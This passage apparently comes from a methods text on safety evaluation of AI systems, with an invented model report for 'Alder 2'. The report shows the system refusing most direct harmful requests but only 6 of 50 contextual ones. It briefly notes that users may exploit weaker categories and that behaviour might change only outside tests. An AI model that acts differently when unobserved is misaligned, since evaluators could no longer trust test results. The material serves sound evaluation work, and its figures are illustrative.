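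Release thresholds stated as abilities have the same weakness. If a developer requires an ability of at least +1, a class 2 system passes under the last convention in the table and fails under the other two, though its behaviour is the same. A threshold stated as a pass rate avoids this, but the developer still has to choose which rate. A class 2 system would meet a requirement of 75% safe responses in the planned use, where it achieves 80.5%, but not a requirement of 75% in every category, because it refuses only 12% of direct requests. The stricter requirement is more sensible if a single failure could be very harmful, or if users can easily switch to direct requests once they notice these work.

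### A model report

The following report is for an invented system, Alder 2. The evaluator started with only the published pass rate and later obtained the item-level results. The classes come from an invented reference table of 2,000 systems from unrelated families, far more than any safety study has had so far.

- System: Alder 2, version of 12 October, with the developer's standard system prompt and no tools.
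- Test: 50 direct and 50 contextual harmful requests in English, with one response to each. A pass is a response that the judge gave its top safety score. Two people regraded 60 responses without seeing the judge's scores and disagreed with it on one.
- Meaning of a higher score: more safe responses to harmful requests like these. It does not measure whether the system answers harmless requests.
- Planned use: a writing assistant. In a random sample of 1,000 harmful requests to the previous version, 90% were contextual.
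- Release rule, set before testing: at least 75% safe responses to harmful requests in the planned use.

| Result | With only the published pass rate | With item-level results |
|---|---|---|
| Pass rate on the test | 50% | 50% |
| Direct requests passed | unknown | 44 of 50 |
| Contextual requests passed | unknown | 6 of 50 |
| Probability of class 1 | 0.7, from the developer's other systems | above 0.999 |
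| Safe responses expected in the planned use | 19.5% if class 1, 80.5% if class 2; average 37.8% | 19.6%, with a 95% interval of about 11% to 28% |
| The same, if 80% of harmful requests are contextual | 27.2% if class 1, 72.8% if class 2; average 40.9% | 27.2% |
| Release rule | 0.3 probability of meeting it | not met |

- Basis of the final estimate: the two category scores, weighted by their shares in the planned use. The estimate does not depend on the class model.
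- Ability: not reported, because item difficulties differ between the classes and no anchor items are available.
- Not covered: long conversations, other languages, and any change in behaviour that occurs only outside tests.
- Recommendation: do not release Alder 2 as a writing assistant. After further safety training, retest it on newly written contextual requests.
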